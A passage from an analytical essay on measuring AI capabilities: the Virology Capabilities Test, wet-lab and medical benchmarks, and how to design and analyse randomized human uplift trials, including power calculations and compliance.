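The most obvious weakness of Freiesleben's proposal is that the network comes from research on people, and abilities that go together in humans may not go together in a language model. Freiesleben accepts this but still recommends starting with the human theory, because readers will understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. That is a good reason to check whether the human pattern holds in models, but it doesn't make the pattern more likely to hold.

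When the scores and the network disagree, either could be wrong, and no rule determines which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. This risks letting a researcher reject benchmarks until only those that agree with the theory remain.

Kearns's finding about size also makes the correlation between reasoning and emotional intelligence scores harder to interpret. Larger models tend to do better at most things, so the two scores could rise together across models even if the abilities are separate. Researchers would have to compare models of similar size, or remove the effect of size statistically, before treating the correlation as a failure of the test.

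Freiesleben offers a philosophical argument and an illustration but no new test results. Kearns reports results on how benchmarks relate to one another. Neither work shows that a reasoning score predicts how well a model does a person's job.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Most claims about dangerous abilities rest on individual benchmarks, few of which are supported by a network or a statistical model. The Virology Capabilities Test is a prominent example. A team mainly from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, created it to measure how well AI systems can work out why a virology laboratory procedure went wrong.

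The test has 322 questions, which PhD-level virologists wrote and validated, according to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*. The questions can include images as well as text, and the team designed them to be hard to answer with a web search. They cover basic knowledge, interpreting what someone sees in the laboratory, and tacit knowledge, which people usually learn through practice.

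OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% of the virology questions correctly, while human experts averaged 22.1%. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* explains that the experts had internet access and answered questions in their own sub-areas. When the team compared o3 with each expert on questions from that expert's specialty, o3 outscored 94% of them.

Luck in the choice of questions can't plausibly explain o3's lead over the experts. With 322 questions, the standard error of o3's score is 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 38% to 49%. o3 scored higher than 94% of the experts, but that percentage doesn't show how much higher, and o3 still got more than half of the test wrong.

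The experts' average is easy to misread as well. A virologist who scores 22.1% on questions chosen for their difficulty may solve most of the problems in an ordinary week. The average also depends on whether partly correct answers earned any marks and how long the experts had for each question. With more time, they might have narrowed the gap.

The result is strong evidence that o3 could correctly answer expert-written troubleshooting questions in virology, and did so more often than most specialists under the test's conditions. The Center for AI Safety concludes that AI has surpassed human experts in practical virology knowledge, which is reasonable if "practical knowledge" means giving correct answers to practical questions. The score is not direct evidence of three other skills that matter in a laboratory.

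A useful answer depends on asking the right question. A virologist who writes a test item includes the details that matter. A beginner, like the amateur who types only "it won't start", may leave out the detail that explains the failure.

Someone using the model's answers in a laboratory also has to notice when one is wrong. Each wrong answer on the test lowered o3's score by one mark, but in a laboratory, a wrong answer that sounds as convincing as a right one could waste weeks of work. An experienced virologist might reject it immediately, while a novice might have no reason to doubt it.

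Finally, a written test doesn't measure whether someone can do the physical work. Its questions can capture only the tacit knowledge that an expert can put into words or a picture. A model may correctly identify careless handling as the cause of a failure, but the person at the bench still needs steady hands and practice. Researchers have since had novices take the same test with AI help, which adds a human user, although the outcome is still written answers.

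The paper introducing the test argues that expert-level troubleshooting of highly dual-use methods, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, is itself a highly dual-use technology. It recommends keeping such abilities out of publicly available systems. This may be a sensible precaution given the harm a mistake could do. But it assumes that people who lack the expertise could use the answers, which the score doesn't test.

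### Raw data from routine laboratory work

Newer benchmarks are meant to cover more of what biologists do. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues criticize most biology benchmarks for containing narrow questions of pure knowledge, when real research is often ambiguous. Their benchmark has 750 tasks that experts wrote to resemble research work.

BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has 100 tasks from everyday work in a wet lab, where people run experiments on biological samples. In each task, an AI agent interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that such work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Benchmarks that use charts and images from scientific papers may leave these out, because authors tend to publish clear images.

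Raw data improves content validity because the agent has to find the signal itself and recognise when the data can't support a conclusion. In a Virology Capabilities Test question, an expert has already chosen the relevant evidence. OpenAI reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, along with areas where models still fall short. The raw-data benchmark has only 100 tasks, so a difference of a few points between two models could easily be due to chance unless item-by-item results show otherwise.

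In a different test, Edison Scientific has agents carry out analyses of laboratory data from published studies, and software compares 138 of their outputs, such as tables of protein abundance, with the published versions. Gemini 4 Argon has the highest average score on the leaderboard, 0.523 out of 1, and GPT-6 Astra has 0.492. These scores measure how well the agents carried out the analyses. They can't replace BioBasicsBench scores, because a biologist glancing at an ambiguous image is doing a different task.

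BioBasicsBench starts after someone has collected the experimental data, so it doesn't test preparing samples, operating instruments or spotting mistakes in time to correct them. It also doesn't include a scientist reading the agent's interpretation and deciding whether to believe it.

Choosing the next experiment is another separate skill. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested it in *LabBench* with 20 real decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. They gave agents the evidence available at the time, but not the laboratory's decision, and marked each proposed next step against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria (95% interval 34–48%) and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5% (33–49%).

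Those scores may understate how good the agents' decisions were. The criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but equally sensible plan. The developers also reworked any task that a solver passed too easily, which makes low scores more likely. Even so, the contrast between interpreting and deciding is a reason not to treat a good score on data interpretation as evidence of general scientific judgement.

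### Why low and high scores need different readings

Reilly and colleagues also found that one-sentence hints brought out knowledge the agents had failed to use. The low scores are therefore evidence that the agents struggle to choose experiments unaided, but poor evidence that they lack the relevant knowledge. An experienced biologist might supply such a hint in passing and get good advice, but a novice probably wouldn't know what hint to give. Researchers who test agents with hints need to check that the hints don't contain the answer, because a hint that does could raise the score of an agent that lacks the knowledge.

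A model can have the ability a benchmark is meant to measure and still score low because it gets the output format wrong. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require a structured output format, which can be difficult for a model. A model that reasons correctly but misplaces a bracket may get no marks. The reviewers recommend testing such incidental skills separately and allowing retries, so that evaluators can tell formatting errors from reasoning errors.

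A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Bean and colleagues cite work by Phuong and colleagues in which the highest scores came from answers that the model rarely produced, so the model could do the tasks but was unlikely to succeed on any given try. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, a single run will usually fail, but the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Repeated attempts help someone who can check every answer automatically, as programmers often can, but are little use to an amateur who has 100 different diagnoses of a broken lawnmower and no quick way to test them.

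A low score is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the evaluators tried hard to elicit it. In an invented example, an evaluator thinks before the test that a model is equally likely to be able or unable to answer a certain kind of question. A model without the ability gets a low score 95% of the time. A model with the ability gets a low score 10% of the time under strong elicitation and 60% of the time under weak elicitation.

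| Elicitation | Chance that the model has the ability, after a low score | Chance that the model has the ability, after a high score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 10% | 95% |
| Weak | 39% | 89% |

After strong elicitation, a low score reduces the chance that the model has the ability from 50% to about 10%. After weak elicitation, a low score reduces it only to 39%, so the evaluator learns little. A high score is convincing in both cases, because poor prompts rarely help a model answer questions that it otherwise couldn't.

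High scores are more vulnerable than low ones to contamination and cheating. If leaked questions let models without the ability score high half the time, a high score under strong elicitation would mean only a 64% chance that the model has the ability. Evaluators should therefore look most closely at leaks and shortcuts when they want to establish an ability, and at the elicitation when they want to rule one out.

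The ability in this calculation is only the ability to answer questions of a certain kind. Even a perfect score on those questions can't show what happens when people use the model, because the calculation includes no data on people using it.

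## Designing a controlled uplift study

Testing the shop's claim that amateurs will repair more engines with the model requires human participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for such trials and a template for stating the result in one sentence. For the workshop, that sentence might be, "Among adults who had never opened an engine, an afternoon's access to the model raised the share of engines repaired by 30 percentage points, compared with a search engine." Changing any part of that sentence changes what the trial estimates, so researchers need to settle each part before recruiting anyone.

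Researchers also need to decide whether they are asking about the present or the future. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) quotes a researcher who thinks safety studies often confuse how well people can use an AI system for a task today with how well they would do a few years after its release, once they have had time to get better at using it. A trial can measure the first directly. Researchers can get closer to the second by recruiting skilled AI users or training participants, but they still have to extrapolate.

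### Whose performance to measure

Novices are the right participants for testing whether AI gives people an ability they lack, and they are fairly easy to recruit. But few of them may succeed at a hard task even with help, and when successes are rare, a trial must be very large to be informative.

Practitioners are a good choice for questions about everyday work, such as whether a garage should buy the model for its mechanics. They can already do the job, so researchers usually look for gains in speed or quality. Their time is expensive, though, and one researcher Paskov and colleagues interviewed studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Experts can show whether the model helps even the most skilled people in a field, and they are more likely to notice bad advice. But narrow specialties have few experts, and a task they nearly always complete leaves little room for improvement.

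Researchers studying misuse also cannot recruit terrorists, so they may use more convenient substitutes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that an AI company's own employees may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and that people with security clearance may know more about the subject. Participants from a single organisation may also help one another. STREAM advises researchers to report how they defined a "novice" and to describe participants' education, scientific background and experience with AI.

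Participants' experience with AI can matter as much as their knowledge of the subject. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends measuring both before assignment, then randomizing separately among people with similar levels, so that chance doesn't put most of the skilled users in one group.

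### What the control group has

A control group with no outside help shows how much the model helps people who have no other source of information. This condition is easy to enforce in a supervised room, but it exaggerates the benefit to anyone who could have looked the answer up. A control group with internet access suits safety testing, because a malicious person already has that access. Giving the control group an older AI system is better when that system is already widely available and the decision is whether to release a new one.

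Ordinary internet access no longer excludes AI, because search engines display AI-written answers and many web pages contain AI-written text. STREAM cites a study in which Anthropic tried to avoid this by giving the control group "2023 level online resources". Blocking certain sites makes the difference in AI access between the groups clearer, but the control group then uses a version of the internet that people outside the trial no longer use.

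Comparing each new model only with the one before can hide a large change. Suppose five successive models each raise the repair rate by 4 points, and the company would be concerned by a rise of 10. None of the five trials would cause concern, even though the rate would have risen by 20 points in total. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. Adding a third group with only the internet would reveal the cumulative change, but the study would need more participants.

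The groups should differ only in access to the AI. If the model comes in a well-designed app and the control group gets a folder of links, some of the apparent uplift may be due to the app. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends giving both groups the same interface, with the AI features turned off for the control group.

### What counts as access

A trial with one model produces evidence about that model, which is what a developer needs before releasing it. Giving participants several models is closer to what a resourceful person would arrange, and it lets them use one model to check another's answers. But the trial then measures the models' combined effect, so researchers can't tell how much any one model contributed.

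A trial that leaves the model's safeguards on tests the product, including its refusals. Turning them off tests how much the model could help someone who got past them. If the trial finds no uplift with safeguards on, either the model would give little help even without them or the safeguards are working. To tell which, the study needs another group that uses the model without safeguards.

Training participants to use AI helps them get more out of it. Most of the researchers interviewed for STREAM thought that participants in a study of maximum capability should either receive training or already know AI tools well. But if researchers train only the AI group, the trial measures the combined effect of access and training, and the training might also teach participants something about the task itself. STREAM suggests training both groups to avoid this.

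Estimating the effect of training requires a group with access to the model but no training. *Beyond Access* (2026) reports a study with such a group in an undergraduate statistics course. During practice, 17 students worked without a language model, 17 used one freely, and 16 used the same model after training and under rules meant to encourage learning. The researchers balanced the groups by hand using earlier marks rather than randomizing, so the groups may have differed in ways the marks didn't capture, such as motivation. The study also can't separate the effect of the training from that of the rules.

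Researchers also choose when participants can use the model. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants had a language model throughout the task, only early, only late or not at all, and had either enough time or too little. The study had 393 participants, but splitting them across eight conditions left only 39 to 52 people in each.

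### Assigning people or tasks

In a between-person trial, researchers randomly choose which people get the model. In a within-person trial, everyone does some tasks with the model and some without, and researchers randomly choose which tasks. METR used the within-person design for its 2025 trial of software developers, which covered 246 tasks, according to Domenic, one of the participants.

A within-person trial can be much more precise because it compares each person with themselves. Suppose repair times vary between people with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 40 minutes, and between engines for the same person with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. If 40 people each repair one engine, 20 with the model and 20 without, the standard error of the difference in average time is:

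√((40² + 20²)/20 + (40² + 20²)/20) = 14.1 minutes

Now suppose that 20 people each repair two engines, one with the model and one without. Each person's general speed affects both of their times equally and cancels out. If the model saves everyone the same amount of time, the standard error is:

√((20² + 20²)/20) = 6.3 minutes

Both trials involve 40 repairs, but the second needs half as many people and has less than half the standard error. However, an amateur who uses the model on the first engine may learn enough to repair the second one faster without it, which makes the model look less useful than it is. This design works well for experienced people with many separate jobs to do, but badly for novices learning a skill over several weeks.

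Between-person trials can be contaminated if participants talk to each other. When half the mechanics in a garage have the model, the other half will soon hear its advice. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole garages to one condition or the other, but mechanics in the same garage provide less information than the same number of mechanics from different garages. The same is true of benchmark items from the same source.

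### What to measure

Written answers are easy to collect and mark, so a trial that uses them can include many people. They are also the outcome most similar to what a benchmark measures. If participants copy the model's replies, they get the model's score, and the trial shows little about what they can do with its advice.

A written plan requires more judgement, but nobody tests whether it would work. Many of the researchers interviewed for STREAM were very doubtful that planning on paper is a good substitute for carrying out a realistic threat. A finished product, such as an engine that runs, is the most direct evidence, but it is slow and expensive to obtain. If almost everyone fails, researchers also learn little about differences between the groups. Recording how many steps each participant completed gets more information from the same people, as long as nobody reports partial progress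 as success.

Completion time is a useful measure when most participants will eventually finish the task. Researchers also have to check quality, because people who work faster may do worse work. Time has become harder to measure. METR (2026) considers its recent measurements unreliable for developers who run several AI agents at once.

A study of what people have learned has to test them without AI. In *Beyond Access*, statistics students in every practice group took all the quizzes and the final exam without help. Their exam marks could therefore show whether practising with AI had taught them anything, while their practice marks could also reflect the AI's work.

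Even a well-chosen outcome usually covers only one way of doing something. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route to causing harm doesn't rule out uplift on routes the study didn't test.

### Blinding the assessors and registering the analysis

Participants know whether they are using an AI system, and those who are may try harder because they expect to succeed. Paskov and colleagues point out that whether this is a flaw depends on the study's question. The extra effort distorts an estimate of what the model itself contributes, but it belongs in an estimate of ordinary use, because customers' expectations can also affect how they work.

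Graders don't need to know which participants had the AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial of 153 novices. Two couriers who took no part in the grading collected the samples, and the graders received samples from both groups mixed together. For written work, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends removing identifying details, shuffling the order and measuring how well graders agree. Some graders may still recognise an AI's writing style.

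Researchers should also publish a dated plan before seeing results, naming the main outcome, the analysis and the reasons for excluding anyone. Otherwise, they could try many analyses and report whichever one looks best. If a model has no effect and a trial tests ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one apparent benefit is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

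Researchers can still make sensible changes to an analysis after registering it. Hong and colleagues first registered a statistical test that works poorly when few people succeed. Few did, so they registered a more suitable test before they learned which results belonged to which group. This meant they couldn't have chosen the new test to favour one group.

### When people don't follow their assignment

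Some people who receive the model will ignore it. In the hypothetical trial below, 100 amateurs get the model and 100 don't. In each group, 60 people are keen enough to use the model if given access. Researchers can identify these people only in the group with access, but the other group probably has about as many because people were assigned at random.

| | Repairs by 60 people who would use the model | Repairs by 40 people who wouldn't | Repairs by all 100 |
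| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model offered | 42 | 10 | 52 |
| Model not offered | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Analysis by assigned group (intention-to-treat analysis) compares all 100 people in one group with all 100 in the other, whether or not they used the model. The difference is 52% − 40% = 12 percentage points, which is the effect of offering people the model.

The model's effect on the people who used it can be estimated from the 12 extra repairs in the group with access. If the offer made no difference to people who ignored it, all 12 came from the 60 users, so the effect on them was 12/60, or 20 percentage points. This is the complier average causal effect, the average effect on people who use the model when they are offered it. Comparing the users' 70% success rate with the control group's 40% gives 30 points, which overstates the effect because the keen people who used the model were better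 at repairs anyway.

The shop should plan around the 12-point figure, since some of its customers will also ignore the tablet. A company worried about a determined attacker, who would certainly use the model, should give more weight to the 20-point figure, although it comes from hobbyists. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends analysis by assigned group as the main result and the complier effect as a check.

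Another common approach, per-protocol analysis, keeps only participants who followed the study's rules. Hong and colleagues used it as a supporting analysis, keeping participants who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions or completed every task early. For one task, the p-value (the probability of a gap between the groups at least that large if AI made no difference) fell from 0.059 for all participants to 0.025 for this subset. But if having the model affects who gives up, the people who remain in the two groups are no longer comparable, even if the p-value is smaller.

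### How many people a trial needs

Suppose the outcome is success or failure, with true success rates of *p₁* without AI and *p₂* with it. If each group has *n* people, the standard error of the difference between the groups is:

√([*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / *n*)

In a one-sided 5% test, researchers report uplift only if the AI group does better by more than 1.645 standard errors. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large 5% of the time. Power is the probability that the trial detects a real effect of a given size. For 90% power, the true difference has to be another 1.282 standard errors above the cutoff, because 90% of results fall above a point that far below the true value. Setting *p₂* − *p₁* equal to 1.645 + 1.282 standard errors and solving for *n* gives:

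*n* per group = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of people with only the internet to complete the main series of tasks, and 40.4% of those who also had AI. At those rates, the required sample size is 8.57 × 0.393 / 0.0467, or about 72 people per group. They aimed for about 75.

Only 6.6% of the internet group actually succeeded. Detecting a doubling to 13.2% would take 8.57 × 0.176 / 0.00436, or about 350 people per group. Success rates vary less from sample to sample when successes are rare, which reduces the required number, but the smaller gap of 6.6 points instead of 21.6 increases it by more because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

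By the same approximation, a trial with 76 people per group has only about a 39% chance of detecting that doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues calculated 36% for a slightly smaller effect.

If five of the 76 people in each group succeed, the observed uplift is zero, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −8 to +8 percentage points, which includes a doubling of the success rate. A null result from a small trial with rare successes therefore does not show that there is no uplift. To support that conclusion, researchers need an interval that excludes every uplift large enough to matter, and they should decide how large that is before they see the data.

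Pilot studies can help researchers avoid such a poor guess about the control rate, although Hong and colleagues ran one and still overestimated it. Trials that compare subgroups need many more people. *Principles and Guidelines* estimates that testing whether AI helps novices more than experts takes about four times the sample needed for the main effect.

### Three ways to state one result

In the workshop trial, 70% of amateurs who had the model repaired their engine, compared with 40% of those who had only a search engine. Researchers could report this result in three ways.

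| Measure | Calculation | Result | Likely impression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference | 70% − 40% | 30 percentage points | 30 more repairs per 100 people |
| Risk ratio | 70% / 40% | 1.75 | Success is 75% more common |
| Odds ratio | (70/30) / (40/60) | 3.5 | Success is three and a half times as common, which is wrong |

The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. Odds ratios are convenient in statistical models, but readers easily mistake them for risk ratios. The two are close when success is rare. If AI raises the success rate from 2% to 4%, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.04, while the difference is only 2 percentage points. The success rate would have doubled, but 96% of people using AI would still fail.

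The risk ratio also depends on whether researchers count successes or failures. In the workshop, for example, the model raised successful repairs by 75% and cut failures by half. Reporting both groups' success rates lets readers calculate all these figures. The difference between the two rates is usually the most useful figure for estimating how many people a product would help. In safety work, even a small difference can matter if many people make the attempt or one success would do great harm.

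### What can go wrong in a trial

Some people in the control group may use AI anyway. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees contrasted this with a drug trial, where the control group probably can't get the drug. Suppose 10 of the 100 amateurs without the model secretly use it, and this raises their chance of success by 20 points. The control group's success rate rises from 40% to 42%, and the measured uplift falls from 12 points to 10. If the researchers find out about the secret use, they can divide the 10 points by the difference in usage between the two groups (60% − 10%) and recover the effect of 20 points on people who follow their assignment.

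To find out whether the control group used AI, researchers need to monitor devices or ask participants. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI. Locked laptops and blocked websites can prevent some of this. Paskov and colleagues also describe "amnesty" periods after a study, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty.

People may also refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR reports that more developers were declining to join its later trial for this reason, and expects the refusals to make AI look less helpful than it is. Randomization can't correct for this, because it makes the groups alike only among people who join. Suppose half of all amateurs would gain 40 points from the model and half would gain 10, an average of 25. If three-quarters of those who would gain 40 refuse to join, the average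 gain among the remaining amateurs is 16 points. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part.

Low effort among participants can make uplift look smaller or larger than it is. Poorly paid participants may give up on a task that a motivated person would finish, so STREAM suggests a fair hourly rate with bonuses for reaching milestones. But bonuses give the control group a reason to cheat. If participants with AI enjoy the work more and keep at it longer, part of the uplift comes from extra effort. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends logging active time and reporting results both with and without an adjustment for it.

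Poor elicitation affects uplift studies as well as benchmarks. Participants may not realise that they can upload a photograph, or may accept the first reply without asking a follow-up question. STREAM also mentions people who rely so heavily on the model that they forget they can search the internet. A low result is still a fair estimate of uplift for similar users, but it is a poor guide to what a practised user could do.

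Finally, the model may change during the study. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available to the team. If everyone switches at the same time, the comparison between groups is still fair, but the result applies to a changing service rather than one model. Hong and colleagues gave their AI group new models as companies released them. This kept the group's access up to date but made it harder to attribute the result to any one model.

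### Where the guidance differs

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects advice on uplift studies, arranged by stage from design to documentation. The three later works have different aims. *Principles and Guidelines* sets out requirements, although nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better studies. It describes STREAM as excluding randomized trials. That is true of STREAM's 28 scored criteria, but a STREAM appendix gives provisional advice on reporting such trials. Paskov and colleagues collect researchers' suggested solutions without endorsing any particular one.

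*Principles and Guidelines* and STREAM disagree most clearly about small trials. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. Under the laboratory trial's original assumptions, a two-sided test at that threshold would require about 141 people per group instead of 72. STREAM accepts that cost may force researchers to run small studies, and says these can still be valuable if the researchers don't overstate the results.

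The stricter threshold of 0.005 reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. At the expected rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, a trial with 75 people per group would have about a 91% chance of detecting the difference under the one-sided 5% test and 57% under the stricter one. That trade may be reasonable for a company claiming that its product helps customers. For a company testing whether its model helps attackers, missing a real effect could be the worse mistake, so failing to reach 0.005 should not count as reassurance.

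Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested removing control participants who break the rules by using AI, while *Principles and Guidelines* keeps everyone in the main analysis. Keeping them is safer, because they may be the most motivated people in the control group, and removing them would then make the AI look more helpful than it is. Researchers can still report the results without them as a check.

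*Principles and Guidelines* recommends putting anonymised data, study materials and AI prompts in public archives. STREAM would let researchers withhold details that could help someone cause harm, and Paskov and colleagues describe a system in which approved readers see more than the public does. Full publication is clearly better for studies of harmless subjects such as lawnmowers, but restricted access seems better for dangerous biology, even though most readers would then have to trust someone else's check of the data.

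## Medical advice: the same models tested alone and with users

Researchers have given models and their users the same medical task, which allows an unusually direct comparison between a model's score and its users' results. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to work out what might be wrong with a patient and what care the patient needed. Three language models also did the task alone. Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks, which is a separate study.

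### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that someone might face at home, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They revised each one until they all agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have, and their combined lists became the answer key. The scenarios included details that didn't matter, so participants had to pick out the ones that did.

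The study randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a course of action and named every condition they considered relevant. A list of conditions counted as correct if at least one matched the answer key, even if the others were wrong.

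People who used a model were worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions. For every model, fewer than 34.5% of users' answers named one. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times the model users' odds (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the model users' answers named one, the control group's rate would be about 47%, or 1.4 times as high, and the uplift would be between −13 and −14 percentage points.

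The trial found no significant difference in how often participants chose the right course of action. Model users chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing. With 600 responses per group, the 95% interval for each comparison extends about 6 points either side of a gap of one or two points, so a benefit of 10 points is unlikely, but a benefit of a few points is possible. On their group's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off using online searches or their own judgment. The trial supports that conclusion for naming conditions, but not for deciding where to seek care.

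### Where the right answer went missing

Each model answered the same questions 60 times per scenario, with the full text in its prompt. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, so readers can see how much performance was lost at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
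| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer contains one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

GPT-4o's score fell 29 points between the solo test and the conversation, and at least another 31 between the conversation and the participant's answer. Command R+ lost fewer points in conversation but more afterwards. It had the lowest solo score of the three models but mentioned relevant conditions to users most often, although the conversation figures are uncertain enough that this lead could be due to chance.

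To find out why models did worse in conversation, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Users mentioned further symptoms later in seven of those 16 conversations, sometimes because the model asked. Because the sample is small, the true share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be causing the symptoms, which limited what the model was likely to suggest.

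The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, once because the user had mentioned Saudi Arabia. In two others, a model gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

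Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, many participants left it out of their answer. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition to 65.7% of its users, and at most 34.5% of its users reported one, so at most 53% of those who had seen a relevant condition can have reported one. For Command R+ the limit is 47%. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

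The scoring rule makes this loss look somewhat worse. Participants had the best chance of a match if they copied down every condition the model mentioned, and narrowing the list, though sensible, risked dropping the right one. A model working alone could also improve its chances by giving a long list. Part of the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% may reflect the length of the answers.

Tested alone, GPT-4o chose the correct course of action in 64.7% of cases, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%. GPT-4o and Command R+ did significantly better than their users, but Llama 3 did not. These scores are lower than the 94.9% for naming possible illnesses, but the choice between staying home and calling an ambulance probably matters more to a patient.

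### Separating the user from the input

The solo test gave each model the complete scenario, while in the trial the models received only what participants typed. The two tests differ in input as well as in the presence of a user, so the difference in results can't all be attributed to people failing to use good advice. A patient at home has no written scenario to paste in. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap", meaning that benchmarks begin after someone has already turned the patient's experience into a clear case. Doctors do this by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after the referral letter and history agreed with the final one in 66 cases.

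One way to separate the two changes is to give the model the full description and then show people its advice. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* with 600 people in Germany who had no professional medical training. Each read one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care, then chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They next saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. The researchers had entered the descriptions themselves, so participants couldn't leave anything out.

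Ada's advice raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, but accuracy barely changed with ChatGPT, from 54.8% to 54.2%. ChatGPT's advice may have been wrong too often, or too vague to change anyone's mind, but incomplete messages can't explain the lack of improvement. In separate interviews, people complained about generic replies and overwhelming amounts of information. The experiment took about four minutes and didn't allow follow-up questions, so participants also missed any help a longer conversation might have given.

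ChatGPT may have had little accuracy to add. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a systematic review, found that average accuracy on this kind of decision ranged from 57.8% to 70.0% across studies of language models and from 47.3% to 62.4% across studies of laypeople. When a model is only slightly more accurate than a person, the person gains little even by always following its advice.

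Changes in input can also affect how newer models perform when no user is involved. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) took 60 of that study's published cases and gave them to six frontier models in several formats. Accuracy across all six was 81.8% with the original structured prompts and between 78.7% and 84.4% in the other formats. More natural wording shifted errors towards too little urgency when the description was sparse and towards too much when it included objective measurements, so it did not make the models uniformly less safe. ChatGPT Health is a different system, so these results don't overturn the finding about it, but they show that the way evaluators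 present a case can cause some of the measured failure.

Chatbots' answers to patients' own questions can also be poor in themselves, whether or not a user misreads them. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors reviewed replies from four chatbots to 222 requests for advice and rated 21.6% of Claude's replies and 43.2% of Llama's as problematic. Those models are now old, but the study suggests that a high score on tidy cases doesn't guarantee good advice.

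### Whether exam questions predicted users' results

Bean and colleagues then tested whether developers could have used a cheaper evaluation to foresee the problems found in the trial. From MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, they selected 236 multiple-choice questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. This gave 30 comparisons, one for each model on each scenario's topic.

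The models' exam scores were higher than users' scores for naming conditions in all 30 comparisons and for choosing care in 26, but they were largely uncorrelated with users' scores. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a topic while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were correct. A developer would have learned little from the exam about which medical topics would cause trouble for the public.

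This is good evidence against relying on exam scores, but the correlation was measured imprecisely. Only six questions were about tinnitus, and ten were about the brain haemorrhage. A score of 80% on six questions has a standard error of about 16 points, and noise of that size weakens any correlation. The comparison is also mainly between topics. With only three models, the trial can't establish whether a model with a much higher exam score would generally help people more.

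### Simulated patients as a substitute for people

Simulated users seem to offer a compromise, since they hold a conversation but cost far less than human participants. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. They gave it the scenario, told it to act as someone without medical knowledge, and asked it to answer the two questions with help from one of the three models.

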